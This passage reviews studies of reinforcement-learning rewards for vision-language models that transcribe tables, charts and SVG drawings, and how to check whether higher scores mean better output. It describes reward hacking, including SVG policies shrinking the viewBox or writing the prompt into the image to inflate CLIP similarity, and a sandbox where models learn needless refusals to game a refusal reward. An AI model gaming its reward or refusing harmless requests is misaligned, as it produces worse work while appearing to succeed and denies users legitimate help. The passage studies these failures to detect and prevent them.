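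Engineers can also control difficulty without giving hints. In *Multimodal Table Understanding with Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) order the training questions from easy to hard so that a model does not train on the hardest ones too early.

### The comparison with plain GRPO

Kang and colleagues compared Table-R1 with supervised fine-tuning alone and with plain GRPO, which used binary rewards and had no warm-up. The 7-billion model reached these accuracies, in percent:

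| Dataset | Untrained | Supervised only | Plain GRPO | Table-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP | 63.8 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| WTQ | 46.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| HiTab | 33.1 | 48.5 | 54.7 | 58.2 |
| TabFact | 7.4 | 73.2 | 11.9 | 73.4 |
| TAT-QA (test only) | 46.5 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 48.1 |
| InfoTabs (test only) | 32.8 | 57.6 | 41.6 | 62.8 |

Averaged over the four training datasets, Table-R1 leads plain GRPO by 16.4 points, 15.4 of which come from TabFact. On the other three, Table-R1 averages 67.0% and plain GRPO 65.7%, with plain GRPO ahead by 2.9 points on WTQ and 3.6 on TAT-QA. The paper's claim that Table-R1 performs comparably to GPT-4o is also based on the training datasets, where Table-R1 averages 68.6% and GPT-4o 66.2%. On the two test-only datasets, GPT-4o leads 66.7% to 55.4%.

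Kang and colleagues attribute plain GRPO's failure on TabFact to the model's low starting accuracy. At 7.4% accuracy, all four answers would be wrong in about 74% of groups if every question were equally hard. But a TabFact statement is either supported or refuted, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 7.4% suggests that the model often failed to give its verdict in a form the scoring program accepted. The transcription scores also suggest this, because the untrained 2-billion-parameter model copied TabFact's tables better than those of any other dataset, yet answered only 8.9% of TabFact's questions correctly. Supervised fine-tuning alone fixed the problem, whatever it was. It brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 73.2%, almost exactly the full method's score, so the graded reward added little.

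These results are also a fairer test of the pilot's claim because they hold model size fixed. Under plain GRPO, the 7-billion model gained 4.5 points on TabFact, where it started lowest, which fits the claim. But on WTQ it started at 46.5%, close to the supposed ideal, and gained only 6.7 points, while on HiTab it started at 33.1% and gained 21.6. The 2-billion model started TabFact at 8.9% and still gained 13.8 points. A very low starting accuracy is evidently a handicap, but above that level it predicts improvement poorly. Leaving out the warm-up cut the 2-billion model's accuracy on TabFact from 60.9% to 20.5%. This supports the claim that the starting point matters, though the warm-up teaches the task itself as well as raising the odds of a useful group.

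A warm-up followed by ordinary GRPO would have been a fairer baseline for Table-R1. The paper reports that combination only for the 2-billion-parameter model on TabMWP, where it scored 76.4% against 83.2% for the full method. According to the ablations, nearly all of that difference comes from the hints.

### Was TEDS gamed?

Kang and colleagues did not test for gaming. They judged transcriptions only by TEDS, the score they had trained on, so the rise from 0.51 to 0.80 could include habits that the formula rewards but a reader would not want, such as filling an illegible cell with a plausible number. Further supervised training, which never uses TEDS as a target, reached 0.84. This is mild evidence against large-scale gaming, because a model that had found a powerful trick in the formula would probably have scored higher than it could by imitating correct tables. Smaller distortions could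 still account for part of the 0.80. The accuracy figures don't show whether the model read tables better or only scored better, because answering depended so little on transcription that accuracy could have ended up near 58.7% either way.

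## Testing whether a higher score means a better result

A training log shows whether the proxy reward rose, but not whether the outputs got better. Checking that requires a measure that training did not use. Researchers have to apply it before training as well as after, because a model that does badly after training may have been just as bad at the start. Kang and colleagues had no such measure for their table transcriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between score and quality to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Higher scores usually go with better outputs early in training, but long optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of output on which nobody has checked whether the score matches quality.

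Two 2026 studies compared rewards for vision-language models against separate judgements of quality. One covered charts, tables and drawings, and the other covered questions about pictures.

### Near-perfect scores for wrong pictures

Liu, Ding and colleagues (*Visual-ERM*, 2026) trained models to turn an image into code or markup that reproduces it. A chart becomes a Python program, a table becomes Markdown, and a drawing becomes SVG, a text format that describes pictures as shapes. Because a program can draw the output, a reward can compare the resulting picture with the original instead of comparing two texts.

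The paper opens with two flawed outputs that score highly. A transcribed table has a TEDS of 0.92, although its heading levels and some of its numbers are wrong. A redrawn chart scores above 0.99 on image similarity, although its colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis are wrong.

The chart's score comes from DINO, an image encoder, which is a network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. DINO learned to give almost the same embedding to a picture and a shifted or resized copy of it. This helps it recognise a dog anywhere in a photograph, but in a chart, moving a bubble changes the data it represents.

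Scores computed from code can miss other flaws. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) compares the type, text, colours and layout of two charts by inspecting the programs that draw them. By this measure, a chart with overlapping labels can still get the full score of 1.

Examples like these show that a score can be wrong, but not that training will push a policy towards the wrongly scored outputs. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw training do this in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*. They trained models to write SVG code, with rewards for similar pixels, similar embeddings and short code. Some policies set a tiny viewBox, which is the part of the drawing plane that the picture shows. In others, the code became drastically shorter. When the task was to draw from a written description, the policy wrote the description into the picture as text, which raised the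 similarity between the two according to CLIP, an encoder for both images and text.

The length reward's formula would encourage the collapse, because it gives the full score to any code up to half as long as the reference but only 0.75 to code as long as the reference.

Embedding similarity is still used. *REChart* (2026), which trains models to edit charts, combines it with comparisons of the code and of the chart's structure.

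### A judge that lists errors

Liu and colleagues replaced these scores with a second model, Visual-ERM, which compares the redrawn picture with the original and lists the differences. Each entry describes an error and rates its severity as 1 for a small blemish, 2 for something that needs correcting before use, or 3 for an error that breaks the structure or misleads the reader.

Visual-ERM is an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on about 340,000 pairs of pictures. For some pairs, strong models inserted errors into correct code, and for others, a weaker model made its own mistakes. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5-mini wrote the lists that Visual-ERM learned to reproduce.

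To get a reward, the training program adds up the severities in the list. If S is the total for one output and M is the largest total in the batch for that task, the reward is

r = 1 + (1 − S / M)

for an output that renders, and 0 for one that does not. (The real formula adds a tiny constant to M.) Suppose an output has one error of each severity, so that S is 6, and the worst output in the batch has a total of 12. The reward is then 1.5.

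Under this formula, an error lowers the reward by the same amount in a large table as in a small one, whereas under TEDS it counts for less in a large table. But if Visual-ERM counted an empty table as one critical error, the total would be 3, and the empty table would earn more than a complete one with four misspelled words. This follows from the arithmetic and is not a reported case, but it's the same kind of flaw as TEDS giving credit to empty grids.

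The severities can also be strange. One of the paper's examples is a table of geothermal power projects, from a test set that human reviewers had checked. A heading that lost its last letter ("EGS Projec") has a severity of 2, higher than the severity of 1 for a depth of 4.3 kilometres that became "B.3".

Liu and colleagues used that test set of 1,335 pairs of pictures to measure how well Visual-ERM finds errors. Visual-ERM had an F1 score of 42% overall and 56% on tables alone. The same model scored 5% overall before fine-tuning, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best commercial model tested, scored 41%. Visual-ERM's severity totals correlated with the reviewed totals at 0.75 for tables and about 0.6 for charts and drawings. Its results may be inflated because it was trained on lists from GPT-5-mini, one of the three models that drafted the test set's answers.

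Visual-ERM is therefore also an imperfect proxy, but its lists contain real information. Liu and colleagues gave the lists to the untrained chart model and had it revise its code three times. Its average score on a chart benchmark rose from 69.6 to 77.6. When the model criticised its own charts instead, the score fell from 69.6 to 65.7.

### What each reward did to the results

Liu and colleagues then trained models with GRPO on different rewards and tested them on public benchmarks. These are the average scores out of 100. VinciCoder's makers had already fine-tuned it for this sort of work.

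| Task and starting model | Before | Embedding reward | TEDS reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | not given | 78.0 |
| Charts, VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | not given | 77.5 |
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| SVG drawings, VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | 86.3 | not given | 91.6 |

Visual-ERM gave the best average in every row. The paper also claims that the other rewards were hacked, but the evidence for this varies by task.

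In the training reward curves for charts, the embedding score and a text-based score rose quickly and levelled off, while the Visual-ERM score kept rising. Liu and colleagues call the plateau consistent with reward hacking. The curves can't distinguish that from a successful run, which also levels off when the policy gets close to the best it can do, or from a similarity score that starts near 1 and has little room to rise.

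The chart benchmark, ChartMimic, can test whether a higher reward means a better result, and its results count against gaming. It averages a rule-based comparison of chart elements with a grade from GPT-4o, and both parts improved. The embedding reward raised Qwen3-VL's average by 6.5 points, more than three quarters of the 8.4 points that Visual-ERM added. VinciCoder gained about half as much from the embedding reward as from Visual-ERM. The paper's statement that the gains in the proxy were "illusory" does not fit these results.

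However, much of the improvement came from more programs running. On the half of ChartMimic where the task is to copy a chart exactly, 82.2% of Qwen3-VL's programs ran before training, 90.8% after training on the embedding reward and 92.5% after training on Visual-ERM. If failed programs score zero, dividing the overall score by these shares gives the average score of the charts that were produced, which is 82.4 before training, 84.3 with the embedding reward and 85.9 with Visual-ERM. A binary reward for code that runs might have achieved a good part of the overall improvement.

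The evidence of harm is much stronger for tables. Liu and colleagues used two versions of the document benchmark OmniDocBench and the table part of another, olmOCRBench.

| Measure | Before | Embedding reward | TEDS reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench, TEDS | 78.9 | 62.2 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| OmniDocBench, structure-only TEDS | 83.9 | 69.5 | 82.9 | 86.3 |
| OmniDocBench, edit distance (lower is better) | 23.2 | 37.0 | 31.6 | 20.7 |
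| Version 1.5, TEDS | 72.7 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 75.4 |
| Version 1.5, structure-only TEDS | 77.2 | 67.4 | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| Version 1.5, edit distance (lower is better) | 26.9 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 24.2 |
| olmOCRBench, tables | 75.3 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 78.1 |

Training on embedding similarity made the model worse on all seven measures and lowered its average by 11.5 points. A chart's overall look conveys some of its content, but a table's content is nearly all small text, and the encoder is not very sensitive to small text.

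Gaming is the most likely explanation, but the published curves for the embedding score come from chart training, so they don't show whether the score rose on tables. If the tables' embedding similarity rose while their text got worse, the policy gamed the reward. If similarity did not rise, the reward may have been too noisy. When every attempt scores about 0.99, GRPO magnifies the small differences between them, so noise in the reward might cause large random updates that damage an already good model. Comparing the average embedding similarity on the test tables before and after training would distinguish between these explanations.

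In the TEDS run, the average fell by 2 points, but the whole fall came from the two edit-distance measures, which compare tables as strings of characters. The average of the other five measures rose from 77.6 to 78.1, and the olmOCRBench score rose by 3.3 points, to slightly above Visual-ERM's. The training reward climbed steadily, yet TEDS on the benchmark improved by only 0.3 points.

A trick that exploits the TEDS formula should also have raised TEDS on the benchmark, unless it relied on a quirk of the training script. The policy may instead have learned the notation of the training references, which earns reward in training but little elsewhere. That could also explain the larger edit distances, because changing notation can alter many characters without changing the tree. Reading the transcriptions would show whether the tables had become worse or were only written differently. The published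 result shows that TEDS was a weak training reward here, but it is poor evidence that the model gamed the metric.

On SVG drawings, the embedding reward lowered a measure of pixel-level similarity from 81.1 to 76.9 and raised a measure of visible difference from 19.2 to 23.3, while CLIP similarity rose from 92.5 to 92.7. Gaming would produce this pattern, but the 0.2 rise in CLIP similarity could be chance. The paper gives only one score for each setting in all these comparisons.

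The extra credit for output that renders does not explain Visual-ERM's lead on tables, because the model still reached 79.0 without that credit. Training on Visual-ERM also did not damage the model's general ability to answer questions about charts and documents. The model averaged 78.3 on five such benchmarks before training and between 78.1 and 78.5 afterwards.

### Keeping the second measure separate

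A benchmark is a useful check only if its measure isn't part of the reward. *MM-ReCoder* uses both kinds of ChartMimic score, rule-based and model-judged, as rewards, but replaces the expensive GPT-4o judge with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. After such training, a higher ChartMimic score is weaker evidence of better charts than it was for Visual-ERM, because a policy that gamed the rules would also score higher on the benchmark.

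A second benchmark can reveal damage that the first one misses. *Breaking the SFT Plateau* (2025) trained a chart model with a reward in which a vision-language model graded the redrawn chart on six aspects, including its data, layout and clarity. *CharTide* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) later tested this model before and after its reinforcement learning. On ChartMimic, its grade from GPT-4o rose from 82.8 to 87.4. On Plot2Code, another chart benchmark, the share of programs that ran fell from 77.3% to 62.9%, and the average quality rating fell from 3.71 to 3.24 out of 10. The charts it did draw were slightly better than before, so the average fell because more programs failed to run. The model may have overfitted to one kind of chart rather than gamed the reward.

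Zheng and colleagues based their own reward on facts that a reader could take from the chart. GPT-5 wrote ten questions about each original chart, and the team kept only charts on which a fixed vision-language model answered at least nine correctly. In training, the same model answers the questions from the redrawn chart, and the reward is the share it gets right plus a weighted embedding similarity. A wrong axis therefore lowers the reward if one of the questions depends on it. The policy trained this way improved on both benchmarks, and its Plot2Code rating rose from 5.17 to 5.60. An error that none of the ten questions covers can lower the reward only through the embedding similarity.

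### A sandbox for measuring gaming

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure gaming directly. They gave Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters a picture and a request. The models had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models with GRPO on rewards with known flaws. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results.

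The simplest reward checked only whether the model refused. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless request earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. If p is the chance that a request is risky, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) points on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing scores higher when p exceeds one third. In the training data, 234 of 649 requests (36%) were risky, so a model that could not tell risky requests from harmless ones would score highest by refusing everything.

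Two measures describe the outcome:

- **Reward hacking rate:** the share of the trained model's outputs that the judge labels as hacking. Its instructions list needless refusals, stock phrases, generic answers and similar faults.
- **Newly rewarded failure rate:** the same share, but counted only over inputs where the training reward scores the trained model's output higher than the fine-tuned model's output.

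The smallest model had a hacking rate of 42.6% with the refusal reward. In several settings, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate, so Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures.

These two numbers don't show that, because neither accounts for whether the fine-tuned model had already failed on the same input. Suppose the fine-tuned model needlessly refuses 40 of 100 requests, and the trained model refuses the same 40 in fewer words. The rewards in this study deduct 0.01 per word, so all 40 refusals now score higher. If the reward also rises on 20 of the 60 good answers, the newly rewarded failure rate is 67% (40 of the 60 responses whose reward rose) and the hacking rate is 40%, even though training caused no new failures. To measure what the name suggests, one would count the inputs on which the model did well before training and failed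 afterwards.

Better evidence comes from a direct comparison, in which the judge scored outputs from before and after training on a scale of 0 to 10. Training with the refusal reward lowered the average score by 0.98 points for the smallest model and by 0.64 points for the largest. For the largest model, 54.9% of the outputs were worse than before. By the judge's scores, then, training made these models worse. But the judge's instructions identified which response came from the trained model, which could have biased the scores in either direction.

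Yao and colleagues also trained a model on questions about charts, rewarding only its format. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. These multiples depend on the starting values; an accuracy of 60%, for example, could never rise 4.7-fold. The small gain in accuracy by itself suggests that the reward was mostly irrelevant rather than harmful. But the judge's scores fell relative to the fine-tuned model as the reward rose, so the answers may have got worse in ways that accuracy does not measure.

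### Partial credit for the right words

Two other rewards in the sandbox included partial credit. One reduced the weight on refusing and added up to 3 points for words shared with a reference answer. This credit grew with the square root of the share of reference words used, so a response with a quarter of the words got half the credit. The other reward added credit for naming things in the picture, also on a square-root scale, and a penalty for words found in neither the reference nor a list of what the picture shows. Each list had about 19 entries, and a response that matched one of them got 23% of the credit.

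The hacking rates on clear-cut requests were as follows:

| Model size (parameters) | Refusal only | With reference words | With named objects as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Giving credit for reference words lowered the rate at every size. This crude graded score helped because a stock refusal shares few words with a useful answer. It also raised the judge's average score above the fine-tuned model's at every size, although 26% to 42% of individual outputs were still worse.

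Giving credit for named objects raised the rate again. Yao and colleagues attribute this to responses that mention objects without using the picture to answer, such as a stock refusal followed by a remark that the image contains knives. The test set had 320 requests, so the difference for the smallest model is about seven responses. A single difference of that size could easily be chance, but the rate rose at all four model sizes.

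When Qwen3-VL-235B checked during training whether a response's claims matched the picture, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but this run used chart questions and the keyword run used safety requests, so the task changed along with the check. Qwen3-VL-235B also judged the final outputs, so a policy that had learned to produce outputs that this model rates well would show a lower hacking rate whether or not its answers had improved. Using a different judge, or having people grade a sample, would remove that second doubt.

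Larger models had lower hacking rates under all three rewards. The threshold of one third may be one reason, since a model that confidently recognises harmless requests gains nothing by refusing them. But larger models may also have failed less often before training, and the rates do not separate the two effects. The smallest model's results support the explanation based on uncertainty. Its rate under the refusal reward rose from 42.6% to 48.1% when the data included requests on the border between harmless and risky. The reward itself favours refusing these requests, because it gives 2 points for refusing one and 0.5 for answering it.

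One test compared training algorithms under an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and much less for anything else. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related method that compares each output with the average of the others in its group. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation weakens extreme rewards. This fits the formula, but the same normalisation also strengthens tiny gaps between rewards. The result is therefore no reason to expect GRPO to resist gaming when rewards are close together, as similarity scores often are.

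Most of the sandbox's rewards are not similarity scores like those used for tables, and refusing a request is a much simpler trick than any that would game TEDS. The study shows that a policy can find an obvious flaw, but not how often policies find subtle ones.

### Changing the input

Researchers can also look for gaming without a judge by changing the picture, which should change any output that depends on it. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to answer questions about videos. To apply this check, Xu asked each test question twice, once with the original video and once with its frames in random order, and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

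Early in training, about 75% to 78% of the answers stayed the same. Between steps 16 and 24 the share jumped to about 91%, and a second run with a different random seed gave almost the same curve. The questions did not change, so the jump must come from a change in the model. The final share alone would not show this, since many questions may not depend on the order of the frames. The second run also makes chance an unlikely explanation. The Visual-ERM comparison has only single scores, so it cannot show that chance is unlikely.

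This test would work well for tables. An engineer could swap two numbers in the source table, render it again and check whether the transcription changes to match. A model that fills in plausible numbers instead of reading them would tend to fail, even if its TEDS score was high.

The test is no longer independent once it becomes part of the reward, as Xu's later runs show. In these runs, Xu subtracted a penalty whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. The share of unchanged answers fell to 67% with a penalty of 1 and to 48% with a penalty of 2. Accuracy also fell, from 82% to 61% and 55% respectively. Xu interprets these results to mean that the penalty removed correct guesses and left the answers that came from watching the video.

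A less favorable explanation is possible because the reward can favor wrong answers. A correct answer in the right format earns 1 point, and a wrong one in the right format earns 0.1. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer that stays the same earns 0, so the model scores higher by answering wrongly. When a single frame is enough to answer a question, the answer should stay the same, so the penalty discourages the correct answer.

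## Splitting the table reward into validity, structure and content

A single total reward may not distinguish a transcribed table with the right layout but wrong text from one with the right text but wrong layout. Suppose a reward gives one point for correct layout and one for correct text. In a group of four attempts, one gets only the layout right and three get only the text right. All four score 1, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model, although each attempt did something worth repeating.

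*CSPO* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem reward ambiguity. It also arises when the totals differ, because GRPO reinforces or discourages an attempt's good text and faulty layout together.

Several teams have responded by scoring the parts of a table separately. Most combine the scores into one number before GRPO uses them. Yang and colleagues keep the scores separate until they assign them to tokens, and their experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from doing so.

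### StrucTab's three terms

Li and colleagues trained StrucTab, a VLM with one billion parameters, to write three things in order: the number of rows and columns, the positions of any merged cells, and the table in HTML. After supervised fine-tuning, they used GRPO on 30,000 tables with eight outputs per table. They did not penalise the policy for drifting away from its starting point. The reward is

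R = 0.4 V + 0.3 S + 0.3 C

where V stands for validity, S for structure and C for content, each between 0 and 1.

Validity is 1 if the row count, the column count and all merged cells match the reference, and 0 otherwise. A readable table with the wrong counts or merges loses only the 0.4 for validity. But if the tags are invalid or the closing table tag is missing, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix sets the whole reward to 0, not just this term.

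For the structure term, which the paper calls the 1D Probe, a program removes all text and lists the cells of both tables row by row. It compares the two lists from the start, checking each cell's row number, tag and attributes, and stops at the first mismatch. The score is the number of cells matched by then divided by the number of cells in the reference. A twelve-cell table scores 3/12 if the first mismatch is at the fourth cell, even if the other eight are correct, and 11/12 if only the last cell is wrong.

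The content term, C, is meant to remove TEDS's penalty for equivalent notations, such as `x^2` and `x^{2}`. A browser renders the output and the reference as images in one fixed style. HunyuanOCR, a text-recognition model that is not updated during training, converts both images back into HTML, and C is the TEDS score between the two HTML versions.

The table below applies these definitions to the earlier sales table, assuming that the frozen reader makes no mistakes and ignores the difference between heading tags and ordinary cell tags.

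| Model's output | Validity | Structure | Content | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| Year headings exchanged | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Every cell blank | 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Perfect copy, headings marked `th` | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| South row written twice | 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| South row missing | 0 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Closing table tag missing | not counted | not counted | not counted | 0.00 |

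A blank grid with the right layout gets 0.81, more than a perfect copy that uses heading tags and about twice as much as a table that is accurate except for one missing row. These totals are calculated from the formula; Li and colleagues did not report these cases. Their policy could already transcribe most tables before reinforcement learning, so it would rarely have produced a blank grid for GRPO to reinforce. Its average output length also stayed fairly steady during training, which would not happen if it were learning to leave cells empty.

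Misread numbers are a more realistic concern. A wrong digit in the sales table lowers the reward by 0.004, less than a third of the reduction under TEDS alone, so differences in layout within a group will usually affect the reward more.

### Why early errors cost more

Li and colleagues base the structure term on the fact that each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, so an early mistake can cause later ones. To test this, they found the first structural error in each of the model's transcriptions, corrected that cell, and had the model continue from there. The rate of structural errors in the rest of the table fell by 75%.

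Part of that drop may come from how errors were counted. If the test paired cells by their position in the list, as the reward does, one missing cell would shift all later cells by one place. The last cell of each row would then be compared with the first cell of the next, and the row numbers would disagree. Correcting the first error would remove those mismatches even if the model wrote the rest of the table as before. The result still suggests that early errors spread, but 75% may overstate the effect.

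The structure term closes one exploit. Under structure-only TEDS, a policy can make up for a badly built heading with many easy rows underneath, whereas here the rows below the first error earn nothing. The term could also create problems of its own, all of them inferred from the algorithm:

- If every attempt in a group fails at the same merged heading, all of them get the same structure score, whatever they do below it. This brings back the reward sparsity that partial credit should relieve.
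- The program compares only as many cells as the shorter list has, so extra rows at the end cost nothing in this term. They do lower the validity and content terms.
- A cell that spells out `colspan="1"` counts as a mismatch with a cell that leaves it out, although the two mean the same.

Because of the first problem, a policy could learn to get the top of a table right and neglect the bottom. There is no sign of this, since structure-only TEDS, which counts errors anywhere in the table, rose on the benchmarks when Li and colleagues switched to the new term.

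### What the frozen reader can miss

The frozen reader makes mistakes even on clean images. Li and colleagues rendered the reference tables of three public benchmarks as images and ran HunyuanOCR on them. Its average TEDS was 90.4, compared with 86.7 on the original images. Differences in notation explain some of the shortfall from 100, but structure-only TEDS was 95.8, so the reader sometimes got the layout wrong too.

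These errors don't lower the score of a perfect copy. The reader always gives the same output for the same picture, so a copy that looks identical to the reference gets full marks even if the reader misreads both. But two different tables may also produce the same reading. If the reader silently corrects a misspelled name, for example, the misspelling goes unpenalized. StrucTab's training also started from HunyuanOCR, so the policy and the reader may well confuse the same characters, though this is again an inference. The benchmarks score StrucTab's HTML directly, without the frozen reader, so a policy that had only learned to exploit the reader would not have improved on them.

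### What StrucTab's experiments compare

Li and colleagues tested each new term on the three public benchmarks and on TableVerse-5K, their own set of 5,000 photographed, printed and handwritten tables. Every reinforcement learning run included the validity term.

| Structure and content rewards | Public, TEDS | Public, structure-only | TableVerse-5K, TEDS | TableVerse-5K, structure-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
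| None (supervised only) | 90.1 | 93.0 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| Structure-only TEDS and TEDS | 91.3 | 94.0 | 86.5 | 91.7 |
| Structure-only TEDS and frozen reader | 91.8 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 92.2 |
| First-mismatch score and TEDS | 91.8 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| First-mismatch score and frozen reader | 92.1 | 95.1 | 87.8 | 92.7 |

Each new term helped on its own, and using both helped most. But ordinary TEDS rewards produced about 60% of the gain over supervised training. The new terms added 0.8 points of TEDS on the public benchmarks and 1.4 on TableVerse-5K. Each setting has only one score, though the improvement is consistent across all four columns.

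Roughly 70% of the new terms' advantage came from hard tables, which make up a fifth of the benchmark. Li and colleagues picked out 1,021 tables from TableVerse-5K on which the supervised model had a structure-only score below 0.75. On these, average TEDS was 0.524 with ordinary TEDS rewards and 0.572 with the new terms.

The paper also credits the first-mismatch score with reducing endless repetition, where a model keeps writing cells and never closes the table. Such outputs fell from 60 to 51 out of 5,000, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

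None of these runs tests the complaint about single totals, because none used TEDS alone. Even the simplest reinforcement-learning run had separate terms for validity, structure and content. Li and colleagues describe the structure term as localised feedback, but their program adds it to the other terms before GRPO computes the advantage. The correct cells before an error therefore get the same advantage as the faulty cell.

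### Sending each reward to its own tokens

Yang and colleagues' method, Component-Specific Policy Optimization (CSPO), does change which tokens receive the credit. It trains a VLM to turn a picture of a table into LaTeX code. A parser with fixed rules divides each output into seven components:

- the packages that the code loads
- the caption
- the structure, meaning the marks that separate cells and rows and the commands that merge cells
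- the text of the cells and its formatting, such as bold type
- the alignment of the columns
- the vertical lines
- the horizontal lines

OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the output's code with the reference code and gives each component a 1 or a 0. For each component, the algorithm computes an advantage from the group's scores on that component alone and applies it only to that component's tokens. In the example at the start of this section, the attempt with the correct layout gets an advantage of 1.73 on its layout tokens and −1.73 on its text tokens. The other three get −0.58 on their layout tokens and 0.58 on their text tokens. This gives every attempt a useful signal, which the tied totals did not.

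Some components are very short. The alignment of all the columns may take ten tokens in an output of 500, so it would have almost no effect on an average over the whole output. CSPO therefore multiplies each component's advantage by the output's length divided by the component's length, which is 50 here. Every token also receives an advantage for the whole output, based on TEDS plus a reward for code that compiles. This whole-output advantage has a weight of 3, and each component's advantage has a weight of 1.

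Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models on 10,000 tables from scientific papers and used 5,000 more for reinforcement learning. Their main measure, overall fidelity, is the share of 4,000 test tables that compile and that GPT-4o judges free of errors in structure, content and style. The 3-billion-parameter model had these results, in percent:

| Training | Overall fidelity | Structure | Content | Style |
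|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.8 | 75.8 | 86.1 | 47.3 |
| GRPO, total reward only | 42.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 50.3 |
| GRPO, component scores added to the total | 42.2 | 76.3 | 87.0 | 50.9 |
| CSPO without the total reward | 44.7 | 77.9 | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| CSPO | 45.2 | 77.6 | 87.0 | 53.6 |

Adding the component scores to the total raised overall fidelity by only 0.2 points, while assigning each score to its own tokens raised it by another 3. Both runs used the same judge's verdicts, so this is good evidence that how credit is assigned matters more than the extra information. With 4,000 test tables, each score has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so the choice of tables is unlikely to explain the difference. Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, however, so chance variation between training runs could still explain it.

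The improvement barely showed in TEDS, which was 87.7 for GRPO and 87.9 for CSPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.7 with either method, though its overall fidelity was higher with CSPO, at 53.0% against 50.6% with GRPO. CSPO's overall fidelity was also 1.6 to 2.4 points higher than GRPO's on two test sets from other sources.

Most of the improvement was in layout and style. Content accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, and removing the rewards for cell text and captions left overall fidelity unchanged at 45.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that content was already good, leaving little room to improve. But about one table in eight still had a content error, and for many readers a wrong number matters more than a misplaced line. These errors may remain partly because the reward gives all the cell text a single score. One wrong digit in a hundred cells lowers the score for every cell token,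 so the reward still penalizes correct cells along with the wrong one.

The effect of each reward component also matches the aspect it targets less neatly than the method's logic suggests. When Yang and colleagues removed the structure reward, structural accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, while line accuracy fell by 3.2. One token can affect several aspects of a table, and the reward for the whole output also covers structure.

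They also tried grading each component from 0 to 3. Overall fidelity was 44.4%, slightly below the 45.2% with right-or-wrong verdicts. Seven right-or-wrong verdicts already give partial credit for the table as a whole, and finer grades within each component didn't help further here.

### Did the policy exploit the judge?

CSPO prevents good text from offsetting bad layout, or the reverse, but it makes training depend on GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o's instructions are deliberately lenient in places. For example, it should accept `$10$` in place of `10` and ignore missing packages that the code does not need. If it also overlooks real errors, such as a wrong digit in a long table, training will not discourage them. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's overall verdict on 89.8% of the 500 outputs they checked. They found errors in about one in ten of the tables that GPT-4o accepted.

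GPT-4o also graded the test tables, so Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three other judges. The strictest, GPT-5.2, accepted 34.5% of the CSPO model's tables and 31.1% of the GRPO model's. That lead of 3.4 points compares with 3.2 under GPT-4o, and 3.6 and 3.9 under the other two judges. If the policy had exploited weaknesses peculiar to GPT-4o, its lead should have shrunk under the other judges, though they could still share some of GPT-4o's weaknesses.

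A second possible exploit comes from the routing. The line component's penalty falls only on line tokens, so a policy that often draws horizontal lines wrongly could avoid it by leaving them all out. The total reward discourages this because Yang and colleagues' version of TEDS counts lines as nodes. Line accuracy also rose slightly for the smaller model, so the policy evidently did not omit lines on a large scale.

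### Comparing pictures of the tables

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Table2LaTeX-RL*, also trained models to write LaTeX, with a reward based on both the code and the rendered table. The code alone is a poor guide. In one of their examples, the reference table has braces around every cell's text that have no visible effect. A model's output without the braces looked identical but had a TEDS of 0.80.

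Their reward has two parts. The first is 1 if structure-only TEDS exceeds 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if CW-SSIM, a measure of image similarity, exceeds 0.6. Code that does not compile gets no image reward. To compute CW-SSIM, a program converts both images to grey, resizes them to match and splits each into four versions, one showing the coarse image and three showing fine detail in different directions. It then compares brightness, contrast and pattern in each version and averages the results.

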